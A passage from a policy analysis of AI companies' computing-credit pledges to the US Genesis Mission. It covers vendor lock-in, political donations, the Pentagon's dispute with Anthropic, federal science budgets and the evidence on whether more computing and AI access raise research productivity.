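Many of the eleven companies that pledged compete with one another, so a laboratory can go to Anthropic or Google if OpenAI raises its prices. Competition probably did help after the $1 offers, since the new prices were still 40–50% below standard ones and Google kept Gemini almost free. But the eleven do not all sell the same thing. Nvidia and AMD, which made 62.5% of the pledges by value, are the only two whose main business is selling AI processors, although Google and AWS also design them. Competition also helps most before a laboratory chooses a supplier, because afterwards a rival has to offer a price low enough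 to cover the cost of moving.

DOE's other safeguard is its statement that products made for the Mission will be "architecture-agnostic". If DOE enforces this, a model that one team builds on AMD's processors should also run on Nvidia's. But DOE made the statement about its agreements with the first 24 partners, and four of the October donors were not among them. The statement also covers what partners produce for the Mission, which may not include a laboratory's own programs, stored data or habits. DOE is also working with companies on open models for science, which would protect a laboratory better because it could keep running them after a donor left.

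In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). This is consistent with lock-in, where an agency finds it hard to switch AI models, but the department may simply have judged Claude the best product.

The Defense Department, by contrast, was able to plan a move within months when it had to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, after its dispute with Anthropic, the department expected to have all its classified AI work on other companies' models by October. Its National Security Agency (NSA) had more trouble. Citing The New York Times, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported that the agency would probably keep Anthropic's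 Mythos model because it lacked enough new chips to run the alternatives. A small laboratory has far less to move than the Pentagon, but it has no staff to spare for the work.

### Medals, donations and share trades

On the day of the summit, Trump gave the National Medal of Science to Elon Musk, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su. Michael Dell, the head of Dell, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella received the National Medal of Technology and Innovation. Mother Jones, citing CNBC, pointed out that all six had donated money to Trump or Republican causes, and accused him of favouring companies that had sought his goodwill.

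The contributions differed widely in kind. Musk spent almost $300 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. Huang and Microsoft each gave $1 million for the inauguration, and Huang also helped pay for the new White House ballroom. Dell has long donated to Trump, but his $6.25 billion, the largest sum on the list, is for children's savings accounts under a government programme.

The medals do not closely match the pledges. Nvidia, AMD and Google made 69% of the pledges by value, but Microsoft, Dell and Musk's companies are not among the eleven donors. Mother Jones does not name a medallist from any of the other eight donors. Some of the choices are also easy to defend on merit, since Huang and Su run the companies that design most of the processors used for AI. The criticism is strongest as a point about access, because the same few executives fund the president's causes, receive honours from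 him and supply the programme he is promoting.

Trump's own investments raise a separate concern. Mother Jones reported that his September financial disclosures show he bought or sold shares in Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell, Tesla and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president. When earlier disclosures drew similar criticism in 2025, the administration said that an outside financial institution manages the portfolio and that neither Trump nor his family has a role in running it.

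If that is accurate, it rebuts the charge that he chose the trades himself. But he can still read his own disclosures, so he knows which companies' success would make him richer. The pledges are too small to move the share price of a company like Nvidia, so the conflict is more serious in decisions about chip exports or large federal contracts than in this one.

### Can the Pentagon use Anthropic's credits?

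The Defense Department takes part in the Genesis Mission but has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government more often uses that label for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The dispute here was about limits Anthropic wanted on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

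In August 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the administration to lift its ban on Anthropic at agencies other than the Pentagon, but left the Pentagon free to bar Claude from its own work, according to NDTV Profit. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

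So scientists at DOE, NASA, NIH and NSF can use the credits, and those at the Defense Department probably cannot. An exception is possible in principle, because the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued use of Anthropic's models by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, according to The Decoder. But parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

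Joint projects, such as the Defense Department's work with the NNSA on weapon components, are the difficult cases. The NNSA is part of DOE, so the Pentagon's designation does not by itself stop NNSA scientists from using Claude. Their military colleagues would probably need another model for their share of the work, and the two groups might then struggle to reproduce each other's results. Avoiding Claude across the whole project would be simpler.

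The Pentagon would not lose much money if it received none of Anthropic's pledge. An even share would be about $3.3 million a year, less than 2% of what the Pentagon expected to commit to the Mission in fiscal 2026.

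## Credits and the federal research budget

The US government distributes about $200 billion a year in research and development (R&D) funding, according to IANS. At that rate, it distributes $2.4 billion in less than four and a half days. If the companies deliver their pledges over three to five years, the credits would total $480 million to $800 million a year at face value, or 0.24% to 0.4% of federal R&D funding.

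The real share is smaller, because this comparison sets companies' list prices against cash. In the earlier example of how to value credits, $50 million at face value was worth $21 million to researchers. At the same ratio, all eleven pledges would be worth roughly $200–340 million a year, less than 0.2% of federal R&D. Gil told an audience in November that he prefers to compare the pledges with the $1 trillion the whole country spends on R&D each year, according to MeriTalk. Even their face value is less than 0.1% of that.

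However, the $200 billion covers far more than science, including the development of weapons and spacecraft. The pledges are much larger relative to the programme they are for. DOE's spending on Genesis projects will reach $434 million in the first year, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. The companies may therefore be promising at least as much each year, at list prices, as DOE is paying its research teams. This helps explain why the Mission's leaders value the pledges and why critics suspect they will replace public money.

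### Requests and appropriations

The president sends Congress a budget request every year, but only Congress can appropriate the money, and the two have differed widely on the budget since 2025. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, a week before the White House announced the pledges.

| Agency ($ billion) | 2026 request | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 |
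| NIH | 27.5 | About 47 | About 41.5 |
| DOE Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.4 | 7.14 |

The cuts Trump proposed for 2026 were the most drastic since the Second World War, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), but Congress reversed most of them in January. NSF's appropriation fell by 3% from the year before, although Trump had wanted to cut it by more than half. The Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, got slightly more than in 2025.

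For 2027 the president asked for almost the same amounts for NSF and the Office of Science as he had the year before. His request for NIH was much milder, a 12% cut according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*, compared with about 40% for 2026. (The NIH amounts in the table are approximate. Klein (2026), in *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, gives $47.2 billion for 2026, and the 2027 figure takes 12% off that.)

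NSF estimates that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals under the 2027 budget request, down from 18%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF's former director told Congress in 2021 that the agency was already funding only half of the work that deserved it. The request would also reduce NSF's spending on AI research from its 2025 level to $655 million.

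The request would cut the Office of Science's biological and environmental research by 54% and its basic energy sciences, which includes chemistry and materials, by 20%. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the cuts would fall mostly on research and much less on running facilities. Fusion is the only division that would get more research money, with a 7% increase.

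The request also included $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, mainly to support three government-controlled AI supercomputers, including Lux. The money would have come from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. The $1.2 billion was for a single year and equals half of what the eleven companies pledged.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The House's bill would instead give the Office of Science $8.5 billion, 1% more than in 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026*. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Neither had become law by late November, and DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on 11 December.

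The complaint that companies are offering credits while Washington defunds science is much truer of the president's budget requests than of what Congress has appropriated. But individual researchers can still lose funding when appropriations are steady, because the agencies decide how to divide most of the money.

### Ended and frozen grants

The Trump administration has ended or frozen thousands of research grants that it says did not match its priorities, according to Riddle's NPR report, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. An agency that ends a grant can often award the remaining money to someone else, so its budget can look healthy even though a laboratory has lost its staff.

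The dollar values of ended grants need as much care as those of credits. In May 2025 DOE ended about $89 million in grants to Harvard University, accusing it of racial discrimination. It acted in coordination with a federal task force, which announced the end of $450 million in Harvard grants from eight agencies. But DOE put its own immediate saving at only $7 million, as the Department of Energy's *ICYMI* (2025) shows, perhaps because Harvard had already spent much of the rest. (A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had cut Harvard's research funding unlawfully.)

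The White House budget office has proposed rules that could lead to more grants ending early. Agencies could stop an award that no longer serves "agency priorities" or the "national interest", and senior political appointees would review every proposal before a funding decision. An executive order from August 2025 already requires senior appointees to review many awards. The proposed rules drew more than 55,000 public comments.

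Researchers planning around this risk might reasonably prefer company credits, but most of those are not firmly committed either.

### What credits can replace

After the October summit, Mother Jones argued that Trump was replacing established research institutions with companies, and doubted that AI could make up for the money lost at agencies such as NIH. Asad Ramzanali, OSTP chief of staff under President Biden, had made a milder version of this criticism in April. He welcomed DOE's $293 million for Genesis projects but told Liu that the Mission could not replace NSF, which had funded the research behind today's AI for decades. NSF replied that its work and DOE's were complementary.

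The administration has not presented the credits as a replacement for grants. But Gil made a broader argument of that kind in April, when he defended the proposed cuts by saying that AI was making research more efficient and that private capital was covering the gap, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026).

The efficiency argument doesn't work for a cut as large as the one to NSF. If the agency's budget fell from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, each remaining dollar would have to produce 2.2 times as much science to keep the total the same. The Genesis Mission's goal is to double productivity within a decade. Even if it met that goal, NSF-funded research would produce about 10% less in ten years than it does now, and much less in the meantime. The argument is more plausible for the Office of Science, where a 15% cut would require a productivity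 gain of about 18%.

Private capital has limits too, even in fields that attract a lot of it. At the event where Gil spoke, Bob Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, warned that the US was falling far behind China in backing the first commercial-scale fusion plants. Mumgaard has an interest in public support for these plants, but his company is also one of the Mission's partners.

Computing credits are a particularly narrow kind of private support. They can't pay salaries or buy laboratory animals or a microscope, so they could replace only the part of a lost grant that the researcher would have spent on computing.

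DOE's early-career awards give university scientists about $875,000 over five years, or $175,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). Suppose a chemist spends that as follows (the breakdown is invented):

- $95,000 on a doctoral student and part of a postdoctoral researcher's salary;
- $60,000 on the university's overheads;
- $10,000 on materials and travel;
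- $10,000 on computing.

If the chemist loses the award and receives $50,000 in credits, the credits replace only the $10,000 for computing, about 6% of what the chemist lost. The other $40,000 could pay for calculations the group could never afford before, but the group would no longer have the people to run them. A group that builds AI models might spend a third of its budget on computing and would recover far more, while a laboratory that studies live mice might recover almost nothing.

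The same credits are more useful if the chemist keeps the award, because they free $10,000 in cash for other expenses and the student is still there to use the remaining $40,000 in credits. Credits therefore work best as a supplement to a grant, so the scientists who have lost the most funding are the least able to use them.

The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science on behalf of universities, laboratories and companies, estimated that an $890 million cut to DOE research would reduce the number of researchers by more than 5,000, or about one for every $178,000 cut. Credits with a face value of $800 million a year would almost equal the cut in dollars but would not pay for any of those jobs. If the full $2.4 billion were cash, it would fund about 2,700 early-career awards at universities, more than three times as many as DOE has made since the programme began in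 2010.

### Farren Isaacs's two grants

In January 2026, Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale University, learned that he could not renew a federal grant because the whole programme was ending. Within months, he had applied to the federal Genesis Mission and won one of its first awards, as Riddle reported.

Isaacs called himself fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI methods to design synthetic genomes, which could help produce medicines or improve crops. He could write a focused proposal on that existing work. A biologist who lost the same grant but had no use for AI in their research would not have had that option.

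His new award is probably much shorter than the old one. All but one of the July winners received a nine-month Phase I award, according to the AAU, a university association, and each award supports a team. Nine months is long enough to test an idea, but a doctoral student needs funding for several years.

Isaacs's case supports the administration in one respect, because the Mission rescued good research. But it did so with a federal grant, and free credits would not have kept his laboratory staffed. A count of cancelled grants could also easily miss his first loss, because the government refused to renew that grant rather than ending it early.

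### The administration's case

Kratsios argues in his July report, "Science: A New Golden Age", that the way the government chooses research is itself a problem. Review panels must reach a consensus, so they tend to favour established programmes and small advances over risky ideas. He wants more money to go to individual scientists and less to institutions.

The report contains several proposals for this:

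- "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer back an unusual proposal that the panel might reject;
- longer grants that support a person, not one project;
- prizes, and promises to buy a product if someone manages to develop it;
- more money for independent research organisations outside universities;
- lower overhead payments to universities.

Kratsios also wants agencies to fully fund and expand the Genesis Mission. Agencies with at least $3 billion in R&D funding had to submit plans within 90 days, by around 20 October.

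Many of these ideas come from researchers who study how science works, and some agencies already use them. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former OSTP adviser now at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought that adopting them across the government could transform research funding, but she wrote that experimentation "cannot compensate for a shrinking base". None of the proposals requires a smaller budget, and an agency could offer golden tickets and longer grants with the money it has now.

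*Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) described the July commitments of $5 billion as a clear sign of this shift towards AI and individual researchers. The Genesis awards fit the shift towards AI much better than the shift towards individuals, because DOE requires teams from different types of organisation and universities lead most of the July projects. The early-career programme, which gave 67 scientists a combined $96 million in October, is closer to what Kratsios proposes for individuals.

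Another of his proposals would require grant recipients to share costs with a private funder or a state or local government, which could make corporate credits more important. DOE already accepts in-kind contributions as a company's share of some projects. If other agencies did the same, a scientist might need a company's credits to qualify for public money, and companies would gain influence over which public projects go ahead. Climate scientists and sociologists would probably find it harder than drug researchers to attract a technology company.

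The historian of science Patrick McCray told Riddle that the report refers to AI more than 100 times and never mentions climate. He considers the Genesis research worthwhile, but thinks the administration's vision leaves out large parts of science, including much of the social sciences.

Lloyd Whitman, who worked at OSTP under Obama and Trump, pointed out in the Atlantic Council's analysis that unless Congress gives agencies more money, they can expand these priorities only by redirecting existing money. Physicists say DOE has already started redirecting money.

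### The dispute over diverted research money

The worries began when DOE created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025. Cho reported in *Science* that observers feared the Office of Science would shrink and be left with the research nobody else wanted. In March 2026 the department announced that it would merge its nuclear and particle physics programmes. Every physicist interviewed for Cho's *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026) expected the programmes to lose money to Genesis, but some researchers thought DOE was merging them because it had lost so many staff.

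A letter to Congress later that month, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, contained harder evidence. Leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics published it, and more than 800 people signed it. Congress had given nuclear physics a record $866 million for 2026, 5% more than the year before. Yet researchers had just learned that most of their research budgets would probably fall by a third, which would end funding for more than a third of university groups.

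According to the letter, the cut had two causes. Congress had told DOE to prioritize running its facilities, such as particle accelerators, and had not provided dedicated money for Genesis. The letter does not estimate how much of the cut came from each.

Klein does divide the reduction between Genesis and other causes, but his figures are weak evidence because he gives no source for them and writes for a company that sells grant-writing software. By his account, nuclear physics grants had fallen 18%, and DOE was redirecting another 10% to Genesis. Together those reductions come to about 26%, of which Genesis would account for a little under a third.

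The longer trend also suggests another cause. While Congress was still working on the 2026 budget, the Energy Sciences Coalition wrote that funding for core research at the Office of Science had fallen by 8.4% over two fiscal years. Both years ended before the Genesis Mission existed.

A separate DOE dispute, easily confused with this one, concerns fiscal 2025, which also ended before the Mission began. Two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked Congress's auditors whether the department had unlawfully moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of clean energy research, according to AIP's *The Week of March 2, 2026* (2026).

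In a November 2026 interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. But he had said earlier in the year that DOE was using its 2026 appropriations to "launch a lot of these efforts", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Congress had provided some money for related work in a 2025 law, including $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI at the NNSA. Neither sum was for the kind of research grants that Genesis teams receive, so much of the $434 million probably came from ordinary research budgets.

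Whether this counts as diversion depends partly on how the word is defined. DOE can usually choose which projects to fund within a broad appropriation, and some Genesis money goes back to the same fields. The October awards include a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on the particles inside protons and neutrons, and another to run a nuclear physics accelerator in Michigan more efficiently. But a physicist who measures rare isotopes without AI cannot get Genesis money, even if DOE counts it as support for nuclear physics.

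The Office of Science's funding reached $8.4 billion in 2026, and its ten laboratories had a record operating budget of $9.8 billion and a record 28,445 staff, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). These totals favour DOE in that they show the office as a whole is not shrinking. They do not resolve the nuclear physicists' complaint that facilities were getting more of a growing budget while university research got less. If the physicists were right, one would expect a record laboratory budget. Comparing what each division paid out in research grants in 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test.

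More money would ease the conflict, and both sides are asking for it. Gil told FedScoop in November that the Mission was "limited by funding" and still needed support from Congress despite companies' contributions. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026) wants at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028, including $400 million more for basic research and $600 million more for national missions such as Genesis. The Senate draft for 2027 would limit Genesis to $468 million, only about 8% above the $434 million DOE is spending on the first year's projects, but it would also restrict how much the department could take from other research.

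## What more computing and AI access do for research

The case for the pledges rests on the assumption that scientists would discover more if they had more computing and better AI tools. According to MeriTalk, Gil said in November that scientists should be limited only by their imagination and ability, not by a shortage of computing. No October credit is publicly known to have reached a researcher, so the evidence has to come from other programmes. Those programmes provide fairly good evidence that many researchers are short of computing, but much less evidence of what they would achieve with more.

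### How far a lack of computing holds researchers back

Academic AI researchers have little computing power of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the processors that do most AI work) at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. Companies produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

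These researchers study AI itself, so they need more computing than most scientists, and their answers are weak evidence about chemists or ecologists. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) found that just under 1% of all scientific papers in 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer. Their search missed about a third of such papers, but even so, most published science does not use the largest machines.

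Free computing also tends to go to universities that already do the most research. Allen and Taufer report that these universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines from 2014 to 2023. Smaller institutions often lack the staff to apply for free computing.

Papers that use more computing tend to be cited slightly more. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected data on the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average. The 20% of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations.

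The true link between GPUs and citations could be stronger than the measured one, because fewer than 40% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and those numbers are unreliable. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked authors what they had used, and 46% of the answers they could check were higher than the published number. The link could also be weaker, because well-equipped groups tend to have famous authors and good students, which would raise their citations anyway.

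Support staff may matter more than machines for research output. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes data from five American research universities, where spending on computing support staff explained 39% of the variation in the number of publications and computing capacity explained 15%. An extra $100,000 a year for staff was associated with about 135 more publications, while the capacity that $100,000 buys was associated with about 49 more.

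Universities that do more research also hire more support staff, and part of the correlation reflects this, so it does not mean that one engineer causes 135 papers. The paper's authors also work at or with university computing centres, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But if the result is even partly right, it matters that credits cannot pay for staff.

The most favourable evidence comes from Bianchini and colleagues, who looked at more than five million papers. They estimated that a paper had about a 5% chance of introducing a new term that later papers reused if it involved neither AI nor supercomputing, 7–8% if it involved one of them and 16% if it involved both. But scientists usually have to compete for supercomputer time, so the papers that used it came disproportionately from projects that reviewers already considered promising.

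### Do scientists who use AI get more done?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI in science. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and uses a language model trained to identify from their titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

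Ambitious scientists at rich universities probably adopted AI first, so the study does not show that giving a scientist AI triples their output. It partly accounts for this by comparing people with similar early careers, and AI users' advantage remained, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause.

Another problem is that the study counts anyone who has published a paper that used AI as an AI user, so scientists who publish more are more likely to be counted. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. If those papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with three would have a 2% chance. The AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect. Comparing scientists with similar early careers would not necessarily remove this bias.

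A 2026 dispute over language models centered on a similar problem. As *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recounts, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that authors who started using these models posted 36–60% more papers, depending on the preprint server. They dated each author's first use to the first month a detector flagged one of the author's abstracts as AI-assisted.

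Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) pointed out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method can show a rise in output when there is none. If the detector flags 10% of papers at random, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of a flag, and an author who posts four has a 34% chance. First flags therefore tend to come in busy months, and the month before, which by definition has no flagged paper, tends to be quieter. The original study compared later output with that quieter month, so output seemed to rise.

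They tested this by replacing the AI detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data" and "paper", which would not be expected to make scientists more productive. Output appeared to rise by about 45% after an author first used one of the words, compared with about 43% in their repeat of the original analysis.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the distortion was real but showed that it did not explain the whole association. For authors whose papers the detector flagged in 2023, they compared output in early 2024 with output in early 2022, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17%, or 25% with a stricter detector setting, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. A more cautious comparison, in which the control group included authors who would adopt AI later,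 gave an increase of about 7%.

So AI use is probably linked to publishing more papers, but the increase is well below the original 36–60%. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it, since researchers who were about to become more productive may have been quicker to try AI. All these figures are counts of papers, which AI makes easier to write whether or not the science improves.

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem. In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues chose about half of 31,000 preprints at random and emailed their authors AI-written feedback (*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, 2026). Those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions over the next month than the others did. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this came to about 78 extra revisions across 15,542 papers. The other authors received no email, so a simple reminder might have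 had some of the same effect. The benefit was clearest for less experienced authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments.

### Whether AI narrows research

AI may help individual scientists while making science as a whole less varied. Hao, Xu and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. This is most likely because scientists who use AI move towards subjects with plentiful data, where it works best. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same popular problems.

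AI agents may have the same tendency. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had agents generate 219,655 research ideas and found them more concentrated than human-written papers in the same areas. In medicine, language models at first widened the range of published knowledge and then narrowed it, according to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026).

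AI's effect on which problems scientists choose may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar problems easier to work on, so scientists spend more time on them. Once AI is capable enough in these models, scientists turn to more unusual problems.

The type of access could matter too. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared 1.1 million papers and found that AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of earlier work. Papers that adapted an AI model to a scientific problem were 10 percentage points more likely to introduce a new term, compared with 2 points for papers that used an existing model.

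If that difference is causal, credits for a finished model such as Claude would mostly help scientists combine existing knowledge. Processor time, which lets them train or adapt their own models, would do more to produce new concepts. But scientists who can adapt a model also have more technical skill, which may explain the difference.

Most of these studies cover older AI, from conventional machine learning to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. By 2026, AI could do much more of the research itself.

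### The HAWK attack

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a new attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that future quantum computers could not break.

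The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in API usage, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and PostQuantum.com reported that its designers withdrew it the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so finding the flaw then cost far less than replacing a standard that banks and governments relied on would have.

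Anthropic's $150 million pledge would pay for 1,500 such runs at $100,000 each, but it would be wrong to expect 1,500 such results, for several reasons.

The $100,000 is the cost of one success and excludes failed attempts on other problems, whose cost is unknown. If every attempt cost that much and one in 20 worked, each result would cost $2 million and the pledge would pay for 75. A benchmark released that month suggests how much success depends on difficulty. Five AI models broke 65–86% of its easier encryption schemes but only six to 12 of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

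Cryptography also suits AI unusually well because a computer can test much of an attack without a laboratory. A proposed drug or battery material needs months or years of physical tests, which API credits cannot pay for.

People still had to manage the project and run computational checks. Willison (2026) quotes one of the prompts Anthropic published, in which a researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Two researchers then needed almost a month to be confident in one of the two cryptographic results Anthropic announced that day. At that rate, checking 1,500 results would take one person about 250 years.

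Finally, there are not 1,500 targets like HAWK. A programme with that much computing would start with the most important problems it could solve and then move on to less valuable ones.

Some of these limits will ease. Newer models should succeed more often and need less prompting, and if token prices fall, the $150 million would pay for more than 1,500 runs. AI can also do more of the checking. The HAWK result is good evidence that $100,000 of AI use can sometimes produce an important discovery, which few people would have believed in 2024, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

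### First results from the Genesis projects

The Genesis Mission's projects are too new to show what more computing and AI access do for research. Most of the first-round projects were due to run until March 2027, so in early December they were little more than halfway through.

In February, Gil promised "quite a lot of results this year", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. He meant mainly supercomputers, software and prepared data, along with some uses of AI in science. The achievements he described in November were also mostly organisational, such as a consortium's growth from about 40 organisations to about 70, as FedScoop reported. They are real achievements for a programme's first year but don't include scientific discoveries.

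The technical claims are mostly about speed. Gil, the Department of Energy's science chief, said on POWER magazine's podcast that some fusion models make predictions thousands of times faster than ordinary simulations. Researchers train these "surrogate" models on the results of slow, detailed simulations to estimate what a new simulation would show. Engineers can compare reactor designs in hours instead of weeks. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a similar model to make electricity grid calculations 100 times faster.

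Speed-ups like these are useful and easy to measure, but a faster design tool doesn't guarantee a better reactor. Engineers still have to check that the surrogate is accurate for designs unlike those it was trained on, and then build the reactor.

Other claims are forecasts. Gil said AI might let grid operators start studying new connections up to a year sooner. He also predicted that AI could accelerate scientific research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). AI is improving quickly enough that a hundredfold speedup isn't absurd for some kinds of research, but no Genesis project has publicly demonstrated one.

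### Experiments, data and trials

Many scientists spend most of a project waiting for something other than a computer. Cells have to grow, patients have to take a drug for months, and a telescope can point at only one part of the sky at a time. Faster computing helps much less in such cases, and simple arithmetic shows how much:

> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not spent on computing + share spent on computing ÷ computing speed-up)

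Suppose computing takes 20% of a project's time and becomes 10,000 times faster. The whole project becomes only 1.25 times faster, because the other 80% takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast computing could double a project's speed only if computing had taken at least half the time.

When AI speeds up a search for materials, the delay can move to laboratory testing. According to a Microsoft article quoted by Bianchini and colleagues, supercomputing alone might examine 1,000 candidates, while AI and supercomputing together examined 32.5 million in 80 hours. Researchers still have to make the best candidates in a laboratory and test whether they work. Bianchini and colleagues name access to data, experiments and human oversight as bottlenecks that computing alone will not remove.

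The administration partly agrees. Kratsios wrote in July that old institutions will slow even the most capable AI, and that people will still have to build instruments and prototypes by hand.

The formula does not account for AI's ability to make some of the slow work unnecessary. If a model can rule out 90 of 100 candidate materials, the laboratory has to test only 10. A drug developer who uses AI to pick better molecules will have fewer failed trials, even if each trial still takes years. AI agents can also take over reading, programming and analysis, so they speed up more of a project than the part people used to call computing.

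The other answer is automated laboratories, like those in the Mission's planned "closed-loop" system. They can run day and night, and they work well for repetitive chemistry and materials research. They help less with clinical trials, field studies or building a new kind of instrument.

The Department of Energy says it is spending $30 million over three years on four robotics and automated-science testbeds at its laboratories. Together with NSF's $400 million for remotely programmable laboratories, that is about $110 million a year. The pledged AI tools and computing come to $480 million to $800 million a year at face value, though the credits may be worth far less, which would narrow the gap. But if experiments are the main bottleneck, another dollar for laboratories would probably do more for research than another dollar of credit.

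### Measuring a doubling of productivity

American science would have to become about 7.2% more productive every year to double its productivity in ten years. Without an agreed measure and a starting value, it is hard to tell whether that is happening.

The Mission's leaders announced the goal without a unit of measurement. According to MeriTalk's account of his November speech, Gil also gave no baseline and declined to tie success to any single result. Kratsios proposed judging his wider reforms by whether researchers a decade from now feel free to pursue important questions that they cannot pursue today. A survey could measure that, but it would not show a doubling.

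Counts of papers, citations and patents are poor measures of how much AI helps research. AI can help scientists write twice as many papers without learning twice as much, and more papers produce more citations. Patents have a similar weakness. A better measure might be the cost of reaching a result that experts specified in advance, such as a battery material with certain properties. That would work only in some fields, so DOE would need several measures and a baseline for each.

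Even with a good measure of productivity, it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the Mission. Companies pay for about $700 billion of the $1 trillion that the country spends on R&D each year, and they are adopting AI for their own reasons. The Genesis projects' $434 million in the first year is about 0.04% of national R&D spending. Productivity could double by 2035 mostly for reasons unrelated to the Mission, or it could fall short because of budget cuts or a lack of laboratories even if the Mission helped.

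The effect of credits is much easier to test than that of the whole Mission, because DOE could distribute some of them by lottery. If 900 research groups qualified, DOE could give 300 of them credits, 300 the same face value in cash, and 300 nothing extra until later. After three years, independent experts could judge each group's results without knowing what it had received.

Comparing groups that got credits with groups that got nothing would show what credits add, and comparing credits with cash would show what a dollar of credit is worth to a scientist. The cash would be expensive, but even a lottery for credits alone would provide better evidence than any of the citation studies.

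A lottery would suit DOE's new metascience initiative, and Kratsios's report recommends that science agencies run controlled experiments on how they fund research. The companies may be the main obstacle, since AWS, for example, would have to leave part of its choice of proposals to chance.
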